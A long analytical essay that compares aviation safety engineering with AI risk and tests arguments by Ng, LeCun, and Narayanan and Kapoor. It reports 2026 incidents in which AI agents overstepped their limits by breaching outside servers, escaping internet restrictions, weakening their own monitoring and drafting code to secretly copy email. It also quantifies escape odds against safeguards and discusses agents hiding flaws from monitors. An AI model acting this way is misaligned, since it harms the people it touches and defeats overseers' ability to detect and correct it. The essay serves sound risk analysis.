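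Engineers can't know which gusts an aircraft will meet, so regulators tell them which to assume. The US rule, eCFR's *Gust and turbulence loads* (14 CFR 25.341), requires designers of airliners to allow for gusts of 56 feet per second (about 17 metres per second) at sea level at normal cruising speeds, with lower values higher up. The gust may come from above, below or the side, and it reaches its peak over a distance of 30 to 350 feet. Designers must test enough distances in that range to find the worst one for each part, because the distance that strains the wing most may differ from the one that strains the tail most. They must also calculate the effect of continuous turbulence.

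The largest load that engineers expect in service is the *limit load*. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) normally requires a safety factor of 1.5, so a part with a limit load of 200 tonnes must be able to bear 300. The margin for the gust can be larger than 50 per cent. Suppose 100 of the 200 tonnes are the load in smooth air, and the gust specified in the rules adds the other 100. The smooth-air load doesn't change, so the part could bear a gust that added 200 tonnes. If the added load is proportional to the gust's strength, that gust would be twice as strong as the one in the rules.

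Crews are not supposed to use up this margin. The FAA's *Turbulence* describes rapidly updated 15-minute forecasts and reports from other pilots, which help airlines route flights around rough air. Pilots who expect turbulence also slow down to reduce the load on the aircraft's structure. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Bumpy Ride Ahead* notes that pilots still have to avoid places where severe turbulence is possible, even though newer airliners withstand it better. The Japan Transport Safety Board considers turbulence still difficult to predict and detect, so it also wants passengers to keep their seat belts fastened whenever they are seated.

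### Injuries, deaths and a break-up

Turbulence seriously injured 23 people on US airlines in 2024, according to the FAA. Twenty were crew, who spend much more of a flight standing than passengers do. The total was the highest since 2009, but US airlines carry hundreds of millions of passengers a year.

Turbulence accounted for 111 of the 295 US airline accidents between 2009 and 2018, according to *Preventing Turbulence-Related Injuries in Part 121 Air Carrier Operations* by Suffern, who works for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. Turbulence accidents were the most common type, but most of them injured someone without damaging the aircraft, according to the NTSB's *Preventing Turbulence-Related Injuries in Air Carrier Operations*.

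Other aircraft fly through the same air less safely. FAA's *Wake & Weather Turbulence Report* (2016) counted 38 fatal accidents involving weather turbulence in the United States from 2002 to 2013. None happened on a flight under the rules for major airlines, and 89 per cent were in the category that covers most private flying. Partial control is therefore enough for airliners that operate with particular precautions, but this result does not extend to flying in general.

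On May 21, 2024, Singapore Airlines flight 321, a Boeing 777 with 229 people on board, was crossing Myanmar when rising air from storm clouds shook it. *B777-300ER, 9V-SWM Turbulence Event over Myanmar* (2026), by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, reconstructs the event from the flight recorders. The vertical acceleration went from 1.35 to minus 1.5 times gravity in 0.6 seconds, enough to lift anyone without a seat belt into the air. Within four more seconds it returned to plus 1.5, and they came down hard. The pilots flew by hand for 21 seconds before turning the autopilot back on, and the aircraft landed in Bangkok within an hour. One passenger died, of heart failure and fluid in the lungs according to the Thai police certificate, and 56 people had serious injuries.

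The crew had little warning. Satellite images showed widespread cloud, but the pilots recalled seeing no weather on their radar displays. The radar's manufacturer found no evidence that it had failed in flight. But crews had previously reported weather missing from the displays on this type of aircraft, and the investigators could not rule out that this had happened again without a fault message. Pilots need to know where the danger is to keep an aircraft within safe limits, and they may not know if an instrument fails without warning.

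Aviation Week's *Tackling Turbulence* describes an earlier case, a 1997 United Airlines flight over the Pacific on which turbulence threw a woman without a seat belt into the ceiling and killed her. As on Flight 321, the aircraft held together.

BOAC flight 911 broke up in turbulence near Mount Fuji on March 5, 1966, killing all 124 people on board. The Boeing 707 was flying from Tokyo to Hong Kong in clear skies, but strong wind crossing the mountain had created violent waves in the air on the far side. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 707-436 G-APFE, Saturday 5 March 1966* quotes the official finding that the turbulence "imposed a gust load considerably in excess of the design limit". Engineers apply a safety factor to an estimate of the worst gust, and that estimate was too low for the conditions near Mount Fuji that day.

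### Why partial control is enough for airliners

Four facts about turbulence make these precautions work:

- Its strength has a known range. Engineers have measured gusts for decades, so a regulator can write down a figure and manufacturers can build to it.
- It does not respond to defences. If a manufacturer strengthens the wing, the wind will not start looking for a weak point in the tail.
- It strikes aircraft separately. Four other flights crossed the same part of Myanmar at about the same time as flight 321, and air traffic controllers there had received no reports of turbulence from other aircraft.
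- The loss from one failure is bounded. The crash near Mount Fuji killed everyone on board, but it did not endanger passengers in other countries.

The range of turbulence is known only approximately, as flight 911 showed. When the estimate is wrong, others can survive the mistake and correct it because aircraft are separate and the damage from each loss is limited. A technology could lack one of these features and still be safe if something else served the same purpose.

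### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wanted governments to ignore probabilities of extinction, describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They think this requires neither drastic policies nor a technical breakthrough. They argue that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, so a system has to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order so literally that it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

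Narayanan and Kapoor would also limit what AI systems can access. They want protections similar to *least privilege*, a computer security rule that gives each person or program only the access it needs for its task. Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* summarises related advice from their book *AI Snake Oil* to secure the physical world instead of trying to restrict AI models. For example, governments would regulate laboratories that can make viruses, and power plants would run on networks with no connection to the internet. These measures would also work against terrorists, so people could adopt them without first settling the argument about rogue AI.

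If this works, limits on access could do for AI roughly what the gust figure and the safety factor do for aircraft.

### Behaviour without a measured range

No regulator could set an equivalent of 56 feet per second for an AI agent. Testers can try an agent in thousands of situations, but users will put it in millions of others, and no scale exists for measuring how much worse those might be. What needs testing also changes as models improve. Building a better aircraft does not make the wind stronger, but a better AI model can do things its predecessor could not, so tests of the old model may reveal little about the new one.

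Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people don't need to predict what an agent will try if they can restrict what it can do. An agent that can read a hospital's appointment book but not change it cannot cancel an operation, whatever it tries. This is a strong reply for most current uses of AI. The agent could still mislead staff who read its summaries, so the hospital would have to check those too, but that is manageable.

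The reply is weaker for agents that are valuable only because they have broad access. An assistant that can read email but not send it is safer, but many customers will pay more for one that can do both. A limit also helps only if it holds, and the one meant to keep OpenAI's agents apart before the Hugging Face break-in did not. Like a wing that breaks below its limit load, it failed under conditions it was supposed to withstand.

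### Safeguards that an agent can study

An agent with a goal may treat a safeguard as an obstacle to get around. Suppose a company's defences block 99 per cent of the ways an agent could get out of its test environment. If the agent tries one way at random, much as a gust hits a plane at random, it has a 1 per cent chance of escaping. If it tries 200 ways, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

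But the company may notice the failures. If staff detect half of the blocked attempts and shut the agent down each time they do, the chance of an eventual escape is 0.01/(1 − 0.99 × 0.5), or about 2 per cent, even if the agent would otherwise have kept trying indefinitely. Detection at that rate can therefore reduce the risk more than making the barrier considerably stronger. The calculation assumes that the agent doesn't learn which attempts staff detect. An agent that could work this out would choose ones they were less likely to notice, and the gust rules don't cover that possibility.

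Aviation has some experience of threats that adapt. After the hijackings of September 11, 2001, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors to keep attackers out. In March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 used such a door to lock out his captain, then flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Airport security would be a less comforting comparison than Ng's turbulence, but a better one for an AI system that might work against its overseers.

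Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still be fairly calm. Hackers adapt all the time, and people still use computers. In *AI Snake Oil* they observe that attackers have long had automated tools for finding flaws in software, but defenders have used the same tools to fix the flaws first. They see no reason to think an AI system acting alone will be more capable than people helped by AI. *Understanding AI* expresses the same confidence, but one reader there compared the argument to the claim that a good guy with a gun will stop a bad one, and thought the outcome could go either way.

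The history of hacking shows that defenders can keep up with opponents about as capable as themselves. They do so by letting many attacks succeed and repairing the damage afterwards, which works only if each attack leaves enough intact to repair. Today's AI agents mostly resemble those opponents. A much more capable agent that hid its purpose from its overseers might not, and the record of human hackers is poor evidence either way.

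### Copies that fail together

A popular AI model runs as many copies at once, all with the same flaws. Suppose a thousand systems each have a 0.1 per cent chance of failing dangerously on a given day. If they fail independently, as aircraft in separate weather mostly do, one fails each day on average. The chance that ten or more fail on the same day is then roughly one in ten million. If instead a single event sets off the same flaw in every copy, all thousand have a 0.1 per cent chance of failing together each day. Both cases average one failure a day, but society can cope with separate failures far more easily than with a thousand at once every few years.

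The average also doesn't show the danger. The identical copies would perform perfectly on 999 days out of 1,000, so an inspector who looked at the past year would probably think them safer than the independent ones.

Connections between systems make this worse. An agent's message can change what another agent does, and a flaw in one company's software can give access to its customers' systems, whereas turbulence does not spread through the radio links between aircraft. Limits on access help here too. Organisations can use models from different developers, introduce updates a few at a time and keep critical networks apart. Many already take similar precautions with ordinary software. These precautions add expense and inconvenience, though, and if only a few developers make the best models, a hospital and its backup may both depend on the same one.

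### How large one loss can be

Most AI failures today are at least as limited as an air crash. A chatbot that invents a legal case can ruin somebody's lawsuit, but it cannot bring down the courts. However, that limit depends on what people use the system for, and the same model may write birthday poems for one customer and run commands on a company's servers for another. An airliner's designers fix the number of seats, which limits how many passengers a crash can kill, but nobody sets a similar limit in advance on what an agent with a bank account, passwords and an internet connection might affect.

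Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people should be slow to hand over such things, and that in risky fields they usually are. If banks and power companies demand years of good performance first, a badly designed agent's flaws will show while it can still do only minor damage. This is probably right about clumsy systems, such as the robot in the shop, but it is less convincing about a system that is friendly only while it is weak.

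Slow adoption also protects people only against AI systems that reach the outside world through customers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and no hospital or bank had decided to trust them. Hugging Face had no say in the experiment.

The remaining protection is to make the most dangerous things hard for anyone to reach. Secure virus laboratories would limit one kind of loss, whatever sort of AI people build. Every laboratory would have to be secure, because a pathogen that escapes from one can spread to every country. The aviation comparison is weakest here, since no aircraft accident has caused growing numbers of other aircraft to crash around the world.

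### The Boeing 737 MAX

In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the danger came from the aircraft's own software. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which made the nose more likely to rise in certain manoeuvres. To make the aircraft handle like its predecessors, Boeing added a program called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

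On October 29, 2018, that sensor gave a false reading on Lion Air flight 610, and MCAS pushed the nose down as if the aircraft were about to stall. The pilots pulled it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea with 189 people on board. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. The day before, another crew had the same problem in the same aircraft and landed safely after cutting power to the motor that moved the tail.

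After that crash, the FAA told airlines about this remedy but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The agency estimated that without a fix there could be as many as 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On March 10, 2019, the same thing happened to Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. Its pilots did cut the power, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the backup wheel by hand. When the power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

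Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. It returned to service after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never push harder than the pilots can pull.

MCAS was not intelligent and had no aim beyond the one Boeing gave it. It did not detect the pilots' resistance or look for a way round it. The crashes are therefore poor evidence that software will develop aims its makers did not intend, but better evidence that a system can defeat the people in charge of it without having any aims of its own. The pilots had an off switch, but one crew didn't know they needed it, and the other used it too late to prevent the crash.

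The 737 MAX case also lacks two of the features that make turbulence manageable. Boeing had misjudged what MCAS could do when a sensor failed, and every MAX had the same flaw, so the first crash was a warning about the whole fleet. But the flaw did not adapt, and each crash killed only the people on one aircraft. Regulators therefore had time to act, although they responded poorly in the first four months.

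The MAX case supports Ng to the extent that people found the fault, corrected it and kept a useful machine. But it doesn't show that this process is dependable, because the second crash happened despite the first and an official estimate that more would follow. Ng's wider claim that AI will become safe in the same way also depends on the two features the MAX still had, and very capable agents might have neither.

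The MCAS case gives more support to Narayanan and Kapoor. Boeing made MCAS safe by reducing what the software could do and ensuring that pilots could always override it, much as the principle of least privilege would recommend. This required no equivalent of AI alignment. The repair has held because MCAS does nothing to regain its earlier authority.

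## Learning from failure in aviation and in AI

The ambitious reading of Ng's partial-control argument is that AI will become safe the way aircraft did, as people study each failure and correct its cause. Boeing fixed the 737 MAX this way, though only after a second crash. Whether the same process can work for AI depends on how aviation turns failures into safer aircraft, and on whether people can survive the AI failures they would need to learn from.

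### Aviation's record

Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT, and his former student Jan Reig Torra measured the risk of flying by counting deaths per passenger boarding. Fortune (2025) gives their worldwide figures:

| Period | Boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

Passengers in the last period were about 39 times as safe as those in the first. According to MIT News, the risk has roughly halved every decade. Barnett calls this "an aerial version of Moore's Law", after the observation that computer chips keep doubling in power.

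IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reported that the fatality risk rose from 0.06 per million flights in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025. Two crashes, of Air India flight 171 and PSA Airlines flight 5342, accounted for more than 77 per cent of the deaths on board in 2025. Even at that year's rate, someone who took one flight a day would fly for about 16,000 years on average before dying in a crash. IATA counted one fatal accident in 2023, seven in 2024 and eight in 2025, out of more than 36 million flights each year. Counts this small vary a lot from year to year, so longer periods show the trend better. Airlines had one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights from 2012 to 2016 and one per 5.6 million from 2021 to 2025, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026).

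Ng is therefore right about the history. Engines, radar and pilot training all improved over the same decades, so accident investigations don't explain all of the gain in safety, but they often showed engineers what to improve.

### How a crash becomes a rule

In May 1952 the Comet, made by the British company de Havilland, became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. A year later one broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, killing 43 people, and the inquiry blamed the storm or the pilot's handling of it. On January 10, 1954, another broke up near the island of Elba, killing 35. The airline, BOAC, grounded its Comets while engineers made dozens of changes, many to prevent fires, and resumed flights in March. On April 8 a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

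The British government then withdrew the aircraft's certificate, and scientists at a state laboratory, the Royal Aircraft Establishment, led the search for the cause. The navy raised wreckage from the seabed off Elba. The scientists put a complete Comet cabin in a tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights. After about 3,000 flights, real and simulated, the cabin split. Small cracks had grown from the corner of an opening in its skin, and the Elba wreckage showed the same kind of damage.

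De Havilland had tested thoroughly for this problem and got a badly misleading result. One of its test sections survived well over 10,000 simulated flights, but engineers had earlier subjected it to much higher pressure, which inadvertently made the metal more resistant to cracking.

A public inquiry published the findings, so de Havilland's American competitors could use them, and regulators tightened their rules on metal fatigue. A redesigned Comet entered service in 1958. The investigators didn't work for the manufacturer, and the government could ground the aircraft until it was fixed.

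Aviation now does these things routinely. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the NTSB can only recommend changes, but the FAA can order them, and an aircraft that doesn't comply cannot legally fly. US law also keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies a little less reason to hide what they know.

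Investigators learn from close calls too. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake there six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for pilots to report such mistakes.

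Aviation's system for learning from accidents still has weaknesses. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* describes IATA's concern that late investigations are holding back safety improvements. With the Comet, people misunderstood the first break-up, near Calcutta, and repaired the wrong things after the second. Fifty-six people died in the Comets that broke up after Calcutta.

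### What tests can't show

Airliners have to be more reliable than any practical test can show, so testing cannot find every fault and people also have to learn from crashes.

According to the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, which advises designers of airliners, a failure that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, should have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. If a system fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is

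*e*^(−λ*t*)

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate λ is no more than one in a billion per hour, a test must be long enough that any system with a higher rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of completing it without a failure. That makes λ*t* about 3, so the test time *t* is about 3 billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years, and a single failure would make the test longer.

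Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the problem in a different way. For an observer who knows nothing else about a program, a run of *t*₀ hours without failure implies that the chance of another *t* hours without failure is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of running perfectly for the next 1,000. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that had run for a million hours without a fault would have an even chance of running for another million without one. If the developer then released a million copies, together they would run for a million hours in the first hour.

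Correcting faults as they appear has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the testing of a command and control system, in which engineers corrected a fault after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that cause failures rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini also cite evidence that the reliability of some large programs eventually stops improving, because a correction can introduce a new fault and the next fix becomes as likely to do harm as good.

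A developer's good record provides only limited reassurance. By a similar calculation, if its last ten products all met the target, an observer with no other information should put the chance that the next one won't at 1/12, or about 8 per cent. Using a second program to catch the first one's mistakes also helps, but less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest, because programs written by separate teams for the same task tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. This is a further reason to doubt the figure of less than 1 per cent that Ng gave the Senate for the chance that other AI systems would fail to stop a rogue one.

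All these calculations are valid only if test conditions resemble those in use, which is hard to arrange even for ordinary software. If an AI agent behaves differently when it expects to be watched, testing it for longer will never make up for the difference.

The FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, and it asks designers to assume that any single part will fail and to make sure that no such failure is catastrophic. Littlewood and Strigini prefer, where possible, to design systems that don't depend on extremely reliable software. Under guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry, for example, engineers could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, so they needed separate safeguards to reach the required level of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor's limits on what AI systems can access follow the same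 reasoning.

### Long service of slowly changing designs

Airliners nevertheless became about as reliable as the FAA requires, as far as anyone can tell from the accident record. John Downer, who studies technology at the University of Bristol, explains how in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. He says accident rates imply that an airliner's critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours, a level of reliability far beyond what engineers could have predicted from tests and models.

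Downer argues that the last part of this reliability came from experience. For a system to fail once in 100,000 hours instead of once in 10,000, its engineers must understand conditions about ten times as rare, and there is always a chance they have missed one. He calls the resulting accidents "rational" because the engineers had good reasons for their mistaken beliefs. The Comet's misleading fatigue test fits this description well. Over decades, manufacturers investigated such failures and removed their causes one by one.

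This works only if the lessons still apply to the next aircraft. Downer therefore stresses that manufacturers kept to a stable basic design, and often delayed or gave up new materials and technologies that promised a competitive advantage. The amount of flying also matters. IATA counted 38.7 million flights in 2025. If they lasted two hours on average, the world's airlines would need about 13 years to fly a billion hours, and each model of aircraft flies only a fraction of those hours. Engineers can combine experience from different models only because the models are so alike.

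According to the publisher's description of Downer's *Rational Accidents* (2024), anyone who fully understands why jetliners don't crash should doubt the safety of other "ultra-reliable" technologies. Few of those technologies have as many machines in service as jetliners do or have changed as little. Nuclear power, for example, has only a few hundred reactors of many designs, so engineers have much less operating experience to learn from.

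An AI model could accumulate a billion hours of service within weeks if a hundred million people each used it for ten hours. But developers replace their leading models within months. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are, so it is hard to tell how far the old model's good record applies to the new one.

Even an established industry can lose what it has learned. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 over Oregon, apparently because someone had not fitted its bolts. Nobody died, but Downer finds this more worrying than a subtle failure because fitting bolts is about the easiest part of making an aircraft reliable. He warns against drawing large conclusions from a small sample, but suspects that Boeing had become less willing to make the expensive choices on which its record depended.

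### LeCun's turbojets

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has long made a version of Ng's argument. In 2023, as TechSpot reported, he told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. He said that human-level AI had not been invented yet, just as turbojets had not been in 1930, and that turbojets later became "incredibly reliable and safe".

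Frank Whittle, a British engineer, applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, but no turbojet ran until 1937. The engines of some early jet fighters needed an overhaul after about 25 hours, whereas some modern engines run for more than 20,000 hours before being removed from the wing. Nobody in 1930 could have worked out all the improvements in between.

In a post quoted on a forum in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, LeCun set out his reasoning more fully. In outline, he argues:

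1. Engineers cannot solve the safety problems of a machine before they know how it will work.
2. Once they have built it, they make it safe by correcting one fault after another, as they did with cars and aircraft.
3. Mistakes along the way may hurt some people but "will not wipe out humanity".
4. Therefore people should expect AI to become safe in the same way.

He doesn't claim this will be easy. His first two premises are broadly true of past technologies, although he overstates the first. Whittle couldn't have designed a modern fuel system, but he could have predicted that an engine burning fuel near passengers would need protection against fire.

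The argument depends mostly on its third premise. The history of turbojets can't support that premise, because the dispute is about whether an AI failure would be as limited as an air crash. The forecast that AI will become safe through repeated correction therefore needs something like the mechanism objection, because people who rely on trial and error first need reason to think that no error will kill everyone.

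LeCun is also calm because he doubts that today's language models will lead to human-level AI. If he is right, present systems may never be dangerous enough to cause extinction. But engineers would then have to start learning again with a new design, and Downer's argument implies that their experience with language models would be of limited use. LeCun could reply that the new design would also start out weak, since he expects progress to pass through a machine about as capable as a rat, which people could correct safely.

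### A failure with no second attempt

The usual reply to LeCun concerns the failures themselves:

1. People learn from a failure only if some of them survive it and can still change the machine.
2. After human extinction nobody would be left, and after a permanent loss of control people could no longer change the machine.
3. So people can't learn to prevent either outcome by first letting it happen.
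4. Therefore they would have to avoid it on every occasion, including the first.

The argument is valid, and its premises are hardly controversial. It would apply to any technology that could cause extinction, but it doesn't show that AI is such a technology or that the first attempt is likely to fail.

If a failure would be final, rapid improvement in later generations of AI does not make up for a high risk in the first. Suppose the first very capable generation has a 10 per cent chance of a disastrous failure, and each later generation has half the chance of the one before. For plane crashes, this would be an excellent record of improvement, and most people would probably accept a few early losses to achieve it. But if the disaster were extinction, the chance that it ever happened would be about 19 per cent, and more than half of that would come from the first generation.

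Some technologies have had to work the first time. No one could repair the Apollo lunar module's ascent engine on the Moon, and if it had failed, the astronauts would have died there. It worked on all six landings. Engineers had fired engines of that design many times on Earth and tested one in space, and the laws of motion were the same on the Moon, so they could study nearly everything about the critical moment beforehand. With AI, people would similarly have to learn from the failures of weaker systems how to prevent a failure they couldn't survive.

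### Whether small failures would give warning

Small failures would help greatly if they had the same causes as large ones and happened much more often. Say that a particular flaw causes a hundred small failures for every disaster, and that people manage to remove it after any given small failure with probability *f*. The chance that the disaster ever happens is then

1 / (1 + 100*f*)

The chance is about 2 per cent if people succeed half the time, about 9 per cent if they succeed one time in ten, and 50 per cent if they succeed one time in a hundred. Many warnings are therefore of little use if people rarely act on them correctly.

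Aviation has examples of each way to waste a warning. In 1953 investigators didn't recognise what a Comet's break-up meant. In 1974 news of a United flight's near miss didn't reach the pilots who needed it. After the first 737 MAX crash, regulators understood enough to expect more crashes, but let the aircraft keep flying.

With AI, the ratio of a hundred to one might not last, because an agent that does minor damage today could do far more if it became more capable. The worst flaw might also produce no small failures, if the system behaved well until nobody could stop it.

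This last possibility should be taken seriously, but it requires the system to be very good at hiding. A weaker system with the same inclination would probably make mistakes, such as getting caught trying to disable its monitoring. That would warn people if they were looking for such signs and recognised the attempt as more than a bug. The value of these small failures depends heavily on how fast AI improves. If abilities improve gradually, clumsy attempts should come before successful ones, but if they improve in a sudden leap, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable, there may be no clumsy stage.

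### The incidents of 2026

The best known of the many warnings about AI in 2026 was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which lasted about two and a half days, from July 11 to 13. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI detected unusual activity on its own side on July 19. OpenAI therefore noticed eight days after the attack began and three days after Hugging Face announced it, whereas an airline normally knows within hours that one of its aircraft is missing.

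The damage was limited and the failure was recoverable. The agents reached dozens of servers and some private data, but OpenAI said that customer data and services were unaffected. According to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI's technical report called the agents' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve a cybersecurity test. The agents pursued a goal their developers had given them, but by means the developers hadn't allowed, which is a kind of failure that theorists had described in advance.

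Stuart Russell told the same newspaper's conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. He said the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computers. "Loss of control" seems a fair description of those days in July, since OpenAI could hardly stop agents whose attack it hadn't noticed. But OpenAI regained control, and people most fear a loss of control they can't reverse.

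Other developers then found problems of their own. At the end of July, Anthropic revealed that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches happened during misconfigured tests going back to April, so at least one of these warnings may have gone unnoticed or unpublished for months.

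In early August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions in its tests. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) names the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one agent tried to trick a person into running malicious code. A government body found this behaviour in systems from two competing companies, so it is hard to blame it all on one company's carelessness.

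By late September, companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. That number can't be compared with a count of air crashes, because it may include many trivial events. Even so, AI developers seem to have plenty of small failures to learn from, and they got this information without anyone dying, which is an advantage over early aviation.

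### What changed, and what happened again

OpenAI paused the training of its latest models after the July attack and had to pause it again in September. On September 20, one of its internal models, while trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog, got past a restriction on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the model kept running for about two and a half hours. The automatic stop that OpenAI expected did not happen, which confused the staff.

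Detection took minutes, compared with days in July. The model also did far less harm and failed to identify the person. But a system had again escaped the limits meant to contain it. The two incidents differ too much in scale to prove a trend, and the details come mostly from OpenAI. Still, they are what one would expect if people were improving faster at detecting escapes than at preventing them.

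In the same week, OpenAI disclosed that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case, they took freely available information and posted it elsewhere online. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, no private information seems to have leaked. OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

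The pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI added two independent blocks, either of which should have been enough to stop the September incident, and began training on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. It also had teams of agents look for ways out. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed on October 1. One was in Brotli, a compression tool that many websites use, and its developers have since released corrected versions. Other people therefore benefited from a fault found in a safety exercise, as they do when aviation's method works at its best.

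Later disclosures were less encouraging. On October 21 OpenAI reported that agents working on programming tasks had weakened or switched off alerts from the system that monitors them (Vedomosti, *OpenAI начала обучать модели ИИ в офлайн-формате*, 2026). This matters more than another escape would, because people can learn only from failures they know about. A cracking wing doesn't interfere with the flight recorder, but if agents can weaken their own monitoring, for whatever reason, a fall in reported incidents might mean either that they are behaving better or that fewer incidents are being detected.

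An incident that OpenAI disclosed on November 18 may illustrate Littlewood and Strigini's warning about corrections. An agent wrote programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI thought the behaviour might stem from training meant to make models resist hidden instructions in the text they read. If so, an attempt to make the model safer gave it a new fault.

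The trouble extended beyond two companies. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* describes unprompted behaviour by agents from Meta, xAI and Google. An owner told an xAI agent four times not to act on its own, and the next morning the agent tried every app it had ever been connected to. This account comes from a company that sells security for AI agents and so has an interest in the story. Meta called its cases isolated incidents.

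### Who investigates an AI failure

Some of aviation's institutions have rough counterparts in AI. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study dangerous AI behaviour, reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards. On October 22 they reported several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

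An aircraft manufacturer can't decide for itself when a grounded fleet is fit to fly. The FAA had to approve Boeing's changes before the 737 MAX could carry passengers again. OpenAI, by contrast, chose to pause training, designed the corrections, judged them sufficient and resumed. It may well have judged correctly, and it deserves credit for stopping when nobody had ordered it to. But a less cautious or more indebted company could have kept training.

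Courts may supply some of the compulsion. A dozen states are suing OpenAI, and California's complaint of November 17 cites the attack on Hugging Face. Lawsuits can make carelessness expensive, but they can also discourage developers from publishing full accounts of their mistakes, since their opponents can use those accounts as evidence. Congress tried to reduce this problem for air accidents by keeping the NTSB's reports out of damages claims.

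Independent investigators would also help to prevent false alarms about AI, which can hinder learning from failures as much as ignoring AI's role in them. In November technical faults disrupted Microsoft, the FAA, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, said on television that an unnamed contact thought superintelligence might be responsible. The affected organisations found other causes, including a software bug and the installation of a router, and nobody has reported evidence that AI was involved.

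Dario Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents behaving like those in July could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He runs a company that competes with OpenAI, and his forecast may be wrong. But aviation's investigators never had to work to such a deadline. The grounded Comets did not become more capable during the months it took to find out why others had broken up, or during the four more years de Havilland took to bring a safe version into service.

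## How safe is safe enough when the loss could be total

Airliners still crash after a century of improvement, but people call them safe because they rarely crash. Anyone who calls AI safe or unsafe must likewise have some acceptable level of risk in mind, whether or not they state it.

ISO/IEC (1990), a guide from two international standards organisations, defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines it as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. Every product carries some risk, so the guide says it is a misunderstanding to think "safe" means protected from all hazards. It recommends the name "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", because buyers might take the word "safety" as a promise.

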